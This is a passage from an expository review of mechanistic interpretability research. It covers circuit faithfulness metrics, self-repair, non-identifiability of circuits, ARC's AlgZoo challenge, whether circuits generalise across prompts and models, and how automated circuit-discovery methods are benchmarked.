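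A circuit's score also depends on the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 6 and 1, and the circuit's are 4 and 2. Wang and colleagues averaged before dividing, which here gives 3 / 3.5, or 86%. Dividing first gives 67% and 200%, which average 133%. Dividing first also gave much higher scores on the real prompts.

Some of these differences arise because the tests measure different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny Tracr model that outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the correct output is 0, 0.5, 0.333, 0.5, 0.4, where the last value is 0.4 because two of the five tokens are "x". One connection in the model matters only because it carries each token's position to an attention head.

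Suppose the contrasting prompt is z, w, w, y, x. The fifth token is in the same position in both prompts, so patching the connection from this prompt preserves the position information and the output doesn't change. By this test, the connection doesn't belong in the circuit. But setting the connection to zero erases the position information and ruins the output, which would count as evidence that it does.

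This explains a puzzling result from Conmy and colleagues, whose ACDC algorithm did poorly on two Tracr models when it used contrasting inputs. They had compared the circuits it found with the circuit that zero ablation requires. When Miller and colleagues used the circuit that resample ablation requires as the reference instead, ACDC and two other algorithms all scored perfectly.

IOI involves a similar choice. Zero ablation tests for a circuit that also computes that a name should come next, while mean ablation supplies that information. Researchers can reasonably want either, as long as they report which one they used. A score that depends on details nobody chose to define the task is harder to defend. The IOI score rose with the number of prompts used to compute the averages, and it was higher when the repeated name came first in the sentence than when it came second.

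Scores for individual IOI prompts also vary widely around the average. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the calculation divides by a logit difference close to zero. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit is faithful on average but not for many individual prompts.

Circuits made of learned features have the same problem. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one feature circuit, meaning its logit difference was more than three times the full model's, and 0.07 for another.

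### Circuits that miss the model's mistakes

The most revealing re-test so far is *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (September 2026), which compares circuits with the full model prompt by prompt and separately examines prompts where the model chooses the wrong answer from a set of candidates. Under mean ablation, the hand-built IOI circuit has a faithfulness of 0.956 but reproduces only 15.2% of the model's errors.

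Both figures can be true because the model rarely makes mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small prefers the wrong one of the two names on 0.7% of IOI prompts. On 1,000 prompts, a procedure that always picked the right name would agree with the model 993 times and reproduce none of its seven errors. A score averaged over all the prompts would barely reflect those seven misses, even though they are the cases a safety researcher most wants to understand.

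The same comparison covers circuits from ACDC, EAP-IG and edge pruning. These circuits and the hand-built one each reproduce 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's correct choices but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. An EAP-IG circuit with 6,498 connections, a fifth of the total, reproduced 51.4% of the errors under resample ablation. On the docstring task, an EAP-IG circuit reproduced 69.4% of the errors but only 65.6% of the correct choices.

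*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) used EAP-IG to build IOI circuits of increasing size in a model with GPT-2 small's layout. Once a circuit reached 85–90% faithfulness, closing most of the remaining gap required a much larger circuit. The original IOI circuit's 87% is in that range. Perhaps a compact mechanism produces most of the behaviour, and the rest depends on small contributions from across the network.

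### Self-repair

Self-repair, the compensation that hid the loss of the Name Movers in IOI, also occurs in other models. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found it between whole attention layers in models trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token. They define

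self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

In one example, a head has a direct effect of 0.5. Ablating it removes nearly all of that effect, but the logit falls by only 0.2, so self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Someone who judged the head by ablation alone would credit it with 0.2, less than half its direct effect.

Part of this happens without any component responding. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a normalisation factor S, which is larger when the numbers in the stream are larger. Ablating a head usually shrinks them, so the new factor S′ is smaller and everything else in the stream counts for more:

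change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

Suppose the logit is 15, S/S′ is 1.02 and the direct effect falls by 0.5. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale has hidden more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair on average, but they treat this figure as rough.

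Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output. If a head adds 1 to a logit and later neurons respond by subtracting 0.7, ablating the head removes both effects, and the logit falls by only 0.3. Copy suppression works in the same way. Self-repair varies greatly between tokens, and ablating a head that had been helping sometimes improves the model's prediction.

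This is a limited problem for circuit discovery, because researchers don't need to know a head's exact effect to decide whether it belongs in a circuit. A few heads usually matter so much more than the others that they still rank at the top even when their effects are greatly underestimated. But borderline heads can be wrongly included or excluded. Researchers can reduce the problem by avoiding zero ablation, by holding the normalisation factor fixed, or by using path patching, as Wang and colleagues did in their search.

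Self-repair also complicates the independence test. After a researcher removes a circuit, the rest of the model may compensate with computation it doesn't normally do. A circuit that fails the test may therefore still describe the intact model accurately.

One of the IOI labels looks wrong, or at least too narrow. Rushing and Nanda report that on more general text, the Backup Name Movers sometimes copy names even without any ablation. "Backup" describes how these heads behave on IOI prompts, but their general function may be much the same as the Name Movers'.

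### More than one circuit can pass

All these tests compare a proposed circuit with the model, but none shows that a different circuit wouldn't pass just as well. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the data can single out one value for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) investigated whether circuit explanations are identifiable in this sense in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*.

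They used networks small enough to try every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". These two always give the same output but have different intermediate steps.

Méloux and colleagues first searched the network for circuits, meaning parts that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and found 85. They then counted the ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates that fit the neurons' activations, and found 535.8 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching for places in the network that respond to interventions just as the algorithm's steps would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each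 algorithm.

Larger networks had more competing explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations from the circuit-first approach rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one explanation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but did not solve the problem. In a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

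These counts exaggerate the difficulty somewhat. Circuits had to be accurate but not minimal, so adding a harmless connection to one produces another valid circuit. However, Méloux and colleagues say that preferring the sparsest circuits still left more than one explanation in their experiments. XOR also has only four possible inputs, whereas researchers can test a language model on a huge number of prompts where two explanations might disagree. The team accepts that its networks are toys, but wants anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale to show that it does.

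The IOI study shows how to choose between explanations. On ordinary prompts, the S-Inhibition Heads could have been signalling either the name to avoid or its position, and only specially altered prompts showed how much each signal matters. Non-identifiability often means that nobody has yet run the experiment that would separate the candidate explanations.

Any explanation that predicts or controls a model well is enough for someone who only wants to do that, but finding out whether the model is concealing its aims requires the correct explanation.

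### The strictest standard

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has proposed a criterion that almost no existing explanation could meet. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of neural networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC put substantial effort into a 432-parameter network but did not fully understand it.

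ARC requires an explanation of a model to estimate how well the model performs by deduction from its structure, rather than by trying examples. ARC then counts the remaining surprise in bits. The total includes every check of the weights that could have come out differently (one bit for a yes-or-no check) and any part of the model's real accuracy that the estimate fails to predict. ARC considers the model fully understood if this total is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the model.

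The smallest example has 10 parameters and finds the smaller of two numbers. It is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. ARC checked the signs of all 10 parameters and the sizes of four of them, at a cost of 14 bits. These show that the possible inputs fall into six regions, and that the model's output follows a simple linear rule in each. In four regions, one comparison per region is enough to show that the model is right, for another 4 bits. In the other two, the model is right only because two coefficients are equal to within one part in 2¹¹, and confirming this costs about 11 bits each time. The total is 14 + 4 + 22 = 40 bits, which ARC thinks is plausibly what training had to supply. The explanation also predicts the error rate:

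1 / (2π × 2¹¹) ≈ 1 / 13,000

The 432-parameter model has 16 neurons and is 95.3% accurate on lists of ten numbers. ARC worked out roughly what five of the neurons compute. One computes the largest number up to the second-last input, and another compares the latest input with the largest so far. Using the same idea, ARC designed a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the other 11 neurons in the trained model have too many connections to separate this way, and ARC could not derive the 95.3% from the weights.

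ARC also has an easier standard, which is to estimate the accuracy at least as well as running the model on random inputs would with the same compute. It says that meeting even this standard would be a major research breakthrough for most of the larger models in the collection, and it has posed the 432-parameter model as an open challenge.

Readers have made some progress. In a LessWrong post, Keane found that the model becomes 100% accurate when every input except the two largest is set to zero, and that almost any ablation badly hurts its performance. He also showed that the whole calculation reduces to a series of linear operations once one knows which neurons are active at each step. He wasn't sure that this answered ARC's question, and no full solution by a person or an AI system seems to have appeared. The closest later result, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more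 efficiently than sampling* (2026), presents a method that beats random sampling on wide networks that still have their random initial weights. This leaves the challenge open, because training gives a network the structure that a circuit study tries to explain.

The IOI circuit would fall far short of passing ARC's test, because nobody can calculate from its 26 heads how often GPT-2 small gets the name right. But the test measures how much an explanation covers, and a partial explanation can still be true. ARC's description of those five neurons is approximately correct even though the other 11 are still not understood. AlgZoo is therefore strong evidence that we won't fully understand a language model any time soon, but much weaker evidence against a claim about what particular heads do.

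### Do algorithms do better?

Automated circuit discovery shares most of these problems. Automated circuits also miss the model's errors, and the algorithms depend on the same ablations and scores. Makou and colleagues note that on IOI, different combinations of method and metric find different sets of heads, and none finds the whole published circuit. Automation can also add uncertainty. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* that a component's causal effect varies a lot from prompt to prompt, and that discovery algorithms amplify this variation.

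The algorithm ACDC found the induction circuit, which did best of the natural circuits in Shi and colleagues' tests. This seems to favour algorithms, but the circuit comes from a two-layer model without MLP layers, where circuits are easier to find by any method.

Role labels are the main exception, because most discovery algorithms don't assign any. A person can get a head's role wrong even if the head belongs in the circuit, and an AI agent has since disputed some published labels.

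A version of causal scrubbing would be the best way to settle a dispute over a circuit. This method, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests what each component does as well as whether it belongs to the circuit. Researchers replace a component's activation with one from another prompt, chosen so that the swap should make no difference if their explanation is right. For example, if a head only signals the position of the repeated name, swapping in its output from a sentence with different names in the same positions should not change the model's choice.

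Supporters of two rival circuits would agree in advance on the prompts, the type of ablation and the score. They would then choose swaps for which their explanations predict different answers, and compare each prediction with what the full model does on that prompt. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so they would have to test a sample. A third circuit might also pass these tests. The prompts should include many that the model gets wrong, since under mean ablation none of the four IOI circuits in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* reproduces even half of the model's errors.

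## Do the findings hold for other prompts, tasks and models?

A circuit can be accurate on the prompts researchers tested but apply to little else. The IOI circuit describes fifteen sentence templates in one small model, and critics suspect that other circuits are just as narrow. How narrow a circuit is depends on what carries over to a new prompt, task or model. A single component might do the same job, different components might carry out the same algorithm, or the whole circuit might reappear, with the same components connected in the same way. Evidence for one of these isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

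### Changing the sentence

The published IOI algorithm removes every name that occurs twice, so it has no answer for prompts in which both names do. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) wrote such prompts in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* and called them DoubleIO. In one, they inserted "Mary was happy" between the trip to the store and John's gift of a drink. TripleIO prompts add "Mary sat on a bench", so the right name occurs three times and the wrong one twice.

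GPT-2 small still prefers the right name on average, though less strongly. The isolated circuit does better than the model:

| Prompts | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

A circuit should not excel at a task that its supposed algorithm can't do. Nainani and colleagues traced the anomaly to the test, which ablates every connection outside the circuit. In the published circuit, the heads that detect repeated names receive input only from the second "John". The ablation therefore removed any sign that "Mary" was repeated too, so the circuit could only suppress "John", which is always the wrong answer. S-Inhibition Head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but favours "John"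 by more than two to one in the isolated circuit.

The team then repeated the path patching on the new prompts to see how GPT-2 small handles them. They found no important new heads. The model again used all 26 heads and all 110 connections of the original circuit. DoubleIO needed only 10 more connections, which carry the information that "Mary" is repeated, and TripleIO needed 20 more. With these added, the circuits reproduce between 76% and 80% of the model's logit difference.

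The components carry over completely and the circuit almost completely, but the three-step algorithm does not. The model detects both repetitions, so some mechanism must determine which name to suppress. Two S-Inhibition Heads attend mostly to "John" even in the full model, which may explain why the model usually answers correctly. The model also does better when the correct name comes first in the sentence, and Previous Token Head 2.2 attends mainly to whichever name came first. Nainani and colleagues leave the rest of the explanation to future work.

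Casper's complaint about Charlie and the roller skates was therefore a fair criticism of the algorithm, but it doesn't follow that the model uses different machinery for such sentences. The new prompts are also still close to the old ones, since they add only a short sentence or two to the usual template. Casper's example has a third person and a quite different structure.

### When searches return different circuits

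Automated searches often return different circuits for different samples of the same kind of prompt. Makou and colleagues investigated whether the model uses different mechanisms in these cases. They used five open models from the Pythia family, which has public training data, ranging from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model had to supply the target. They varied only how common the words were in the training data, using four frequency bands and a mixture. They ran ACDC on three separate samples for each in every model, which gave 75 circuits.

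Overlap here is the number of connections that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. Between frequency bands, the average overlap ranged from 0.76 in the smallest model to 0.37 in the largest. Circuits from the same band overlapped hardly any more, at 0.80 and 0.39. Most of the difference between circuits therefore came from running the search again on a new sample, so the figures are little evidence that the models handle rare and common words differently.

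They also tested what the differing connections do. They started with the connections found in all five conditions, added those found in only one, and measured how much accuracy improved:

transfer efficiency = average gain on the other conditions / gain on the condition where the search found them

A value of 1 means the supposedly specialised connections help equally on all bands. The models scored between 0.81 and 0.97. In the largest model, these connections raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on their own band and by 73 on the others. The researchers also swapped the model's activations at the last word between prompts from different bands. In all but the smallest model, the output followed the swapped-in prompt at least 94% of the time.

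Whether a circuit appears to hold across conditions depends heavily on how finely researchers test it. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of each component they select, but Makou and colleagues kept only the selected connections. With only the connections common to all five conditions, the largest model answered correctly about 12% of the time. Keeping the same components' other outgoing connections raised accuracy by 85 percentage points. The looser test can make an incomplete circuit look nearly perfect, and it hides that many different sets of connections would work.

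A method that finds no difference might be unable to detect one. The team therefore trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or recall one from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In these models, the search found circuits for copying and recall with an overlap of only 0.21, and the connections specific to one task did not help with the other.

These results show that different circuits can implement the same mechanism, but not that a task always has a single mechanism, since there was little reason to expect a special procedure for copying rare words. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement also found that connections transferred well between frequency bands, but it too varied only word frequency.

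### When the same task has several mechanisms

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made changes that could plausibly matter more. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: IOI, recalling which object is in which box, addition, and continuing a repeated sequence. Some variants had three people instead of two, for example, or letters instead of names. For each variant they used EAP-IG to find a circuit, keeping the 5% of connections with the highest scores, and then tested whether it also worked on another variant. Across GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, they compared 136 pairs:

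| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Objects in boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Some failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

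The 86 pairs with one-way transfer are hard to interpret. Rai and colleagues say that one mechanism may include the other, or that the two may partly overlap. A circuit could also fail on the other variant because it lacks a few connections. The original IOI circuit lacked only ten of the connections needed for DoubleIO, and few people would call that a separate mechanism. Makou and colleagues also found that transfer was stronger in one direction, although their other tests indicated a single mechanism. In their largest model, circuits found with rarer words were right 92% of the time on common words, but only 72% in the other direction.

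The seven pairs where neither circuit transfers are much better evidence of distinct mechanisms, and four of the seven are variants of IOI. The circuits in these seven pairs also overlapped less than those in the other pairs, with a median overlap of 0.45. But the median overlap was nearly the same for one-way transfer (0.55) and two-way transfer (0.54), so overlap could not distinguish between them.

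In a further experiment, Rai and colleagues mixed addition prompts and box prompts in equal numbers and ran an ordinary circuit search on Llama-3.1-8B. The search found a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Circuits found on either task alone failed on the other, scoring −0.17 and 0.12. Nearly all the connections in the mixed circuit also appeared in one or both of the separate circuits. A circuit reported for a whole task can therefore score well even if it combines two mechanisms. The same concern applies to hand-built circuits if the researchers averaged their measurements over varied prompts.

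Their remedy is to group the prompts by which connections matter for each one, then look for a circuit in each group. The grouping separated the two variants in all seven of the clearest cases, although the resulting circuits divided cleanly in only four. On the other pairs, the method did not consistently do better than random grouping.

### Reuse between IOI and coloured objects

Merullo and colleagues tested circuit reuse on a task that looks very different from IOI. The model reads a list of three coloured objects and must name the colour of one. GPT-2 Medium always names one of the three colours, but picks the right one only 49.6% of the time.

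The 78% overlap is for the 2% of heads that matter most in each task. Of 32 such heads, 25 appear in both circuits. In both tasks, the model detects a repeated word and uses it to direct the heads that copy the answer. In IOI, the repetition steers those heads' attention away from the wrong answer. Three "content gatherer" heads use it in the coloured objects task to direct attention to the right one. Blocking the content gatherers' attention to the question reduced accuracy to 35%, close to guessing among three colours, while doing the same to random heads left it at about 50%.

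The IOI circuit's inhibition heads are also active on the coloured-objects task, but they don't help because they spread their signal over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make this part of the circuit behave as it does in IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7% and later heads responded as the IOI circuit predicts. This is better evidence than the 78%, because it tests how the parts work together. However, it shows only that the IOI mechanism can solve the coloured-objects task. The unmodified model doesn't use the mechanism that way, which is partly why it does so badly.

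The researchers chose coloured objects because they expected the two tasks to need similar processing. They found essentially no overlap between the heads in GPT-2 small's IOI and greater-than circuits, so different tasks do not always reuse the same heads.

### Counting down in a 70-billion-parameter model

A more ambitious approach is to start from one explained task and search ordinary text for other places where the same mechanism operates. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) tried this on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*. Gurnee and Ameisen also worked on the study of how Haiku breaks lines.

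The starting task was an instruction such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". For lengths below 11 words, the model almost always writes exactly the number requested. To find where it stores the length, the researchers took two prompts that asked for the same last word but different lengths. They ran the model on the prompt for the longer sentence and stopped it where the shorter one would end. Then they replaced the activations at "-word" with those from the other prompt, one layer at a time. If the model now predicted "telescope", the activations swapped in at that layer carried the length.

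The swap worked from about layer 4 to layer 18 and had almost no effect after that. Later positions must therefore get the length from "-word" by layer 18. Only three attention heads in layer 18 move a noticeable amount of information from "-word" to later positions. One is most active fairly early in the sentence, another in the middle and the third just before the end. Their combined output rises steadily and peaks just before the sentence reaches its target length, whatever that length is, so Dunefsky and colleagues call them countdown heads.

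They next studied lengths that the prompt doesn't state. Each prompt contained two random strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, followed by a third, which the model normally expects to be as long as the others. The researchers replaced the activations at the marks that close the first two strings with activations from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then expected the third string to end at about the shorter length. This is good causal evidence that it infers a target length and stores it at the closing marks.

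The link from there to the countdown heads rests on similarity. The three heads share one set of keys, and the keys for a stated length are similar to those for an inferred one. When the researchers matched each length in one kind of prompt with its most similar counterpart in another, the relationship was nearly linear (R² between 0.93 and 0.97). The keys for target lengths and the queries for current positions each lie along a curve, and the two curves are aligned so that a position best matches the length it equals. Haiku's line-breaking mechanism has the same geometry.

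To find other uses, they built probes from the output of layer 18's attention on the sentence task:

probe for distance d = average output at d words from the end − average output everywhere else

The researchers scored 10,000 samples of general text and 5,000 chatbot conversations by multiplying each probe with the model's activations, and kept passages that scored 1 or more. Claude Opus 4.6 summarised and labelled these passages. The researchers then picked out examples they found interesting, including tweets quoted in news articles, DNA sequences, SHA-256 hashes (fixed-length digital fingerprints), haikus and text table cells.

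This is a promising answer to the objection that case studies cover too little. One artificial task led to a search that took little effort and suggested many more, which challenges the assumption behind the labour objection that explaining one behaviour saves little work on the next. The DNA sequences found in the search also inspired the experiments with repeated strings.

Most of the wider claim is still untested. Dunefsky and colleagues intervened only on the sentence task and on random strings. For tweets, hashes, haikus and tables, they know only that the probe gives a high score, which could happen even if the model didn't need the countdown heads there. The two interventions also replaced all the activations at a word or closing mark, so they show where the length is stored but not which heads read it. The researchers chose the three heads by the size of their output and don't report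 ablating them. They also don't say how many of the high-scoring passages had nothing to do with counting down. Ablating the three heads on a random sample of the high-scoring passages, and comparing the damage with that from ablating other heads in the same layer, would settle much of this.

### From one model to another

No component literally carries over to another model. Researchers can only find one of the same type, or a similar algorithm.

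The most systematic evidence comes from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), which followed circuits for four tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The tasks were IOI, greater-than, subject–verb agreement and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name. At many points in training, the team used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

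The relevant types of head appeared at similar points in training in models of different sizes. Name Movers, for example, emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens. Individual heads sometimes lost their role later, but other heads took over and the IOI algorithm stayed the same. The algorithm was also similar across model sizes, although larger models used more components. Here the algorithm was more stable than the components that carry it out, the reverse of what happened when researchers changed the IOI prompts.

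The same type of head can have the opposite effect in another model. Copy suppression heads hurt GPT-2 small's performance on IOI, but Tigges and colleagues found that they help in Pythia by lowering the score of the wrong name. Merullo and colleagues found one negative head in GPT-2 Medium that attends only to the repeated name and contributes more to the logit difference than any other head.

Tigges and colleagues picked tasks that other researchers had already explained and that even small models can do, so they were likely to find familiar mechanisms. Makou and colleagues also point out that the study compared circuits at the level of whole components and did not test whether the structural changes it found made any functional difference.

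The early evidence on much larger models comes from a 2023 study of Chinchilla. Its account of the letter-copying heads held up only partly when the answers were labelled with random letters, so an explanation can fail to generalise even within a single model and task. Merullo and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 Medium, a model about 200 times smaller, that play a similar role to one type of head in the Chinchilla study, and they adopted that study's term for them, "content gatherer".

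The newer evidence is a striking match between the countdown mechanism and Haiku's line breaking, since the models come from different companies and the tasks differ. But the similarity is in geometry, the people who noticed it knew what to look for, and the researchers could not compare the results of the same intervention on both models. Rai and colleagues found a simpler pattern in the variants they tested. Circuits for repeated sequences transferred between all variants in all three models, while most circuits for IOI variants did not transfer both ways in any of them. The newest models in these studies date from 2024.

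### A fair measure of coverage

None of these results shows what share of a model's behaviour known circuits explain, because researchers chose all the tasks. The finding that attribution graphs give insight on about a quarter of prompts also comes from prompts the team selected.

A fair study would sample the behaviours at random. "Behaviour" has no natural unit, and a task name may cover several mechanisms, so the simplest thing to sample is single predictions. Researchers could proceed as follows:

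1. Draw N random positions from ordinary text, conversations and code, and record the model's prediction at each.
2. Before any experiments, list the mechanisms already known in that model, and state which should be at work at each position.
3. Keep only those mechanisms, ablate everything else, and measure how far the prediction moves.
4. Try to find a circuit for each prediction that remains unexplained, within a fixed amount of time, and publish the failures as well.
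5. Have someone who has not seen the circuit write varied prompts for the same behaviour, and test the explanation on those.

For the third step, the measure that McDougall and colleagues used for a single head would extend to a whole model:

coverage = 1 − ΣD(only known mechanisms kept) / ΣD(everything ablated)

where D is the divergence from the model's normal prediction, summed over all N positions. Dividing after summing keeps single prompts from distorting the score.

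The fourth step would show how often a readable mechanism exists, and the fifth would show how far it extends. With 100 predictions and a 25% success rate, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points. The search would take one person about ten weeks at four hours per circuit, which is in line with Anthropic's estimate of a few hours for an attribution graph.

Most predictions in ordinary text are routine, and a model could score well because its grammatical predictions are easy to explain. A second sample should come from situations that matter for safety, such as refusals or false statements, again drawn at random from a list fixed in advance. Critics and defenders could both state beforehand what coverage they expect on each sample.

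## Can automated methods do without hand-made reference answers?

Measuring coverage across many models would take far more circuits than people can trace by hand, so researchers would have to trust algorithms to find most of them. So far that trust is based largely on hand-built circuits. When Conmy and colleagues introduced ACDC, their main evidence that it worked was that it rediscovered circuits people had already found.

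ACDC's best result was on the greater-than task, where it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections, and all 68 were in the hand-built circuit. This can't be luck. Even if the hand-built circuit had contained a tenth of the model's connections, 68 random picks would all land inside it about once in 10⁶⁸ attempts.

To compare algorithms more systematically, Conmy and colleagues treated each published circuit as an answer key and computed two rates:

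true-positive rate = reference connections the algorithm found / all reference connections

false-positive rate = other connections the algorithm kept / all other connections

A looser threshold raises both the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate. Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives an ROC curve, and the area under it (AUC) summarises the algorithm's performance. An AUC of 1 means the algorithm ranks every reference connection above every non-reference connection, while random ranking would give 0.5. ACDC had a higher AUC than two older methods on three of the five tasks: IOI, greater-than and one of two tiny Tracr models.

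A high AUC can overstate how well an algorithm recovers a circuit, because so few connections belong to the circuit. Suppose the reference circuit contains 100 of a model's 32,000 connections. An algorithm that finds 90% of them with a 1% false-positive rate returns 90 correct connections and 319 wrong ones.

### When the answer key is wrong

The more serious problem is that the reference answer may be wrong. Suppose a model's real circuit has 120 connections, and the researchers who traced it by hand published 100, of which 80 are real and 20 are not. A perfect algorithm would return the 120 real connections, but it would be scored as finding only 80% of the reference and making 40 false positives. An algorithm that copied the researchers' mistakes would get a perfect score, so tuning an algorithm to this score would train it to make the same mistakes.

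Published circuits do have such defects, as the re-tests of IOI showed. An algorithm could also lose points for finding a different set of connections that works equally well, like those Makou and colleagues found.

Recovering a hand-made circuit is still useful evidence, but it mainly shows that an algorithm can find what people found. ACDC's agreement with the researchers is also not very independent evidence, because ACDC automates the same kind of patching they used. Both circuits could lack a component that patching tends to miss. Conmy and colleagues call their measures imperfect and supplement the comparison with tests that don't need a published circuit.

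### Models with a known circuit

One way around the problem is to build a model whose circuit is known in advance, like the compiled Tracr models. InterpBench instead provides models trained to implement a chosen circuit, so their weights come from training even though a person picked the mechanism.

Compiled models and models trained towards a chosen circuit both provide reference answers without a case study, but they are artificial. There is no reason to expect a compiled model to contain backup heads, neurons that serve several purposes, or the many small contributions that make GPT-2 small hard to explain. Training towards a chosen circuit gives more natural weights, but the developers still decide which components should matter. An algorithm could do well on such models and fail on ordinary ones. Knowing how a model was built doesn't settle every dispute either, since Miller and colleagues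 showed that the correct circuit in a model compiled with Tracr depends on the type of ablation.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) included a test of this kind in their benchmark, *MIB*. They followed the InterpBench approach and trained a model to solve IOI with a known circuit. The best discovery method they tested, a version of EAP-IG, reached an AUC of 0.81. Patching every connection exactly, which the faster methods approximate, scored 0.28, below the 0.44 from scoring connections at random. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have run exact patching on too few prompts because it is slow, and that testing connections one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. Random scoring should average 0.5, so results from this single model are also somewhat noisy.

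Exact patching was the best method tested for IOI on the real GPT-2 small. The artificial model is probably misleading to some extent about which methods work on natural models, and the tests probably also measure somewhat different things.

### Scoring circuits without an answer key

The rest of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) evaluates circuits by what they do. Its circuit track has four tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions at two levels of difficulty. The natural models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). Mueller and colleagues focus on pairs of tasks and models in which the model is at least 75% accurate.

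They fix the contrasting prompt for every example, and define a circuit's faithfulness as

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A circuit scores 0 if it does no better than the fully ablated model and 1 if it matches the full model. Each method has to supply circuits of several sizes, from 0.1% of the connections upwards. If C_k is its circuit with a share k of the connections, the benchmark computes

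CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that make the right answer as strong as possible. CMD, the integrated circuit–model distance, is 0 if the circuits match the model's preference at every size, and rises whether they overshoot or fall short. For example, if a method's circuits have a faithfulness of 0.5 over half the range of sizes and 1.5 over the other half, CPR is 1, the same as for a perfect match, but CMD is 0.5. CMD is therefore the better measure for explaining how a model works, including its mistakes. It also accounts for negative heads, which a search for high performance tends to drop.

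Mueller and colleagues found that EAP-IG, in the version that averages gradients between the two inputs, was the best method on average on both measures. A shared task in 2025 then invited other researchers to beat the benchmark's baselines on prompts they couldn't see. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report eight methods from three teams in the circuit track. These are some of the CMD scores, where lower is better and a dash means no result:

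| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 0.02 | – | – |
| Stable connections only | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – |
| Scoring whole paths | 0.02 | 0.57 | – | – |

"Stable connections only" reran EAP-IG on resampled data and discarded connections whose estimated effect kept switching between positive and negative. The method did very well on IOI but badly on multiple choice with Llama. The hybrid ensemble averages the scores of three EAP variants and edge pruning. It led on CPR, scoring 2.43 on IOI in GPT-2 small against 1.85 for EAP-IG.

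Other papers have since added entries. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that, compared with the original MIB baselines, the attribution method RelP had the best CMD on three of five Llama-3.1 tasks and the second best on the other two. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports results comparable to EAP and EAP-IG across four model families.

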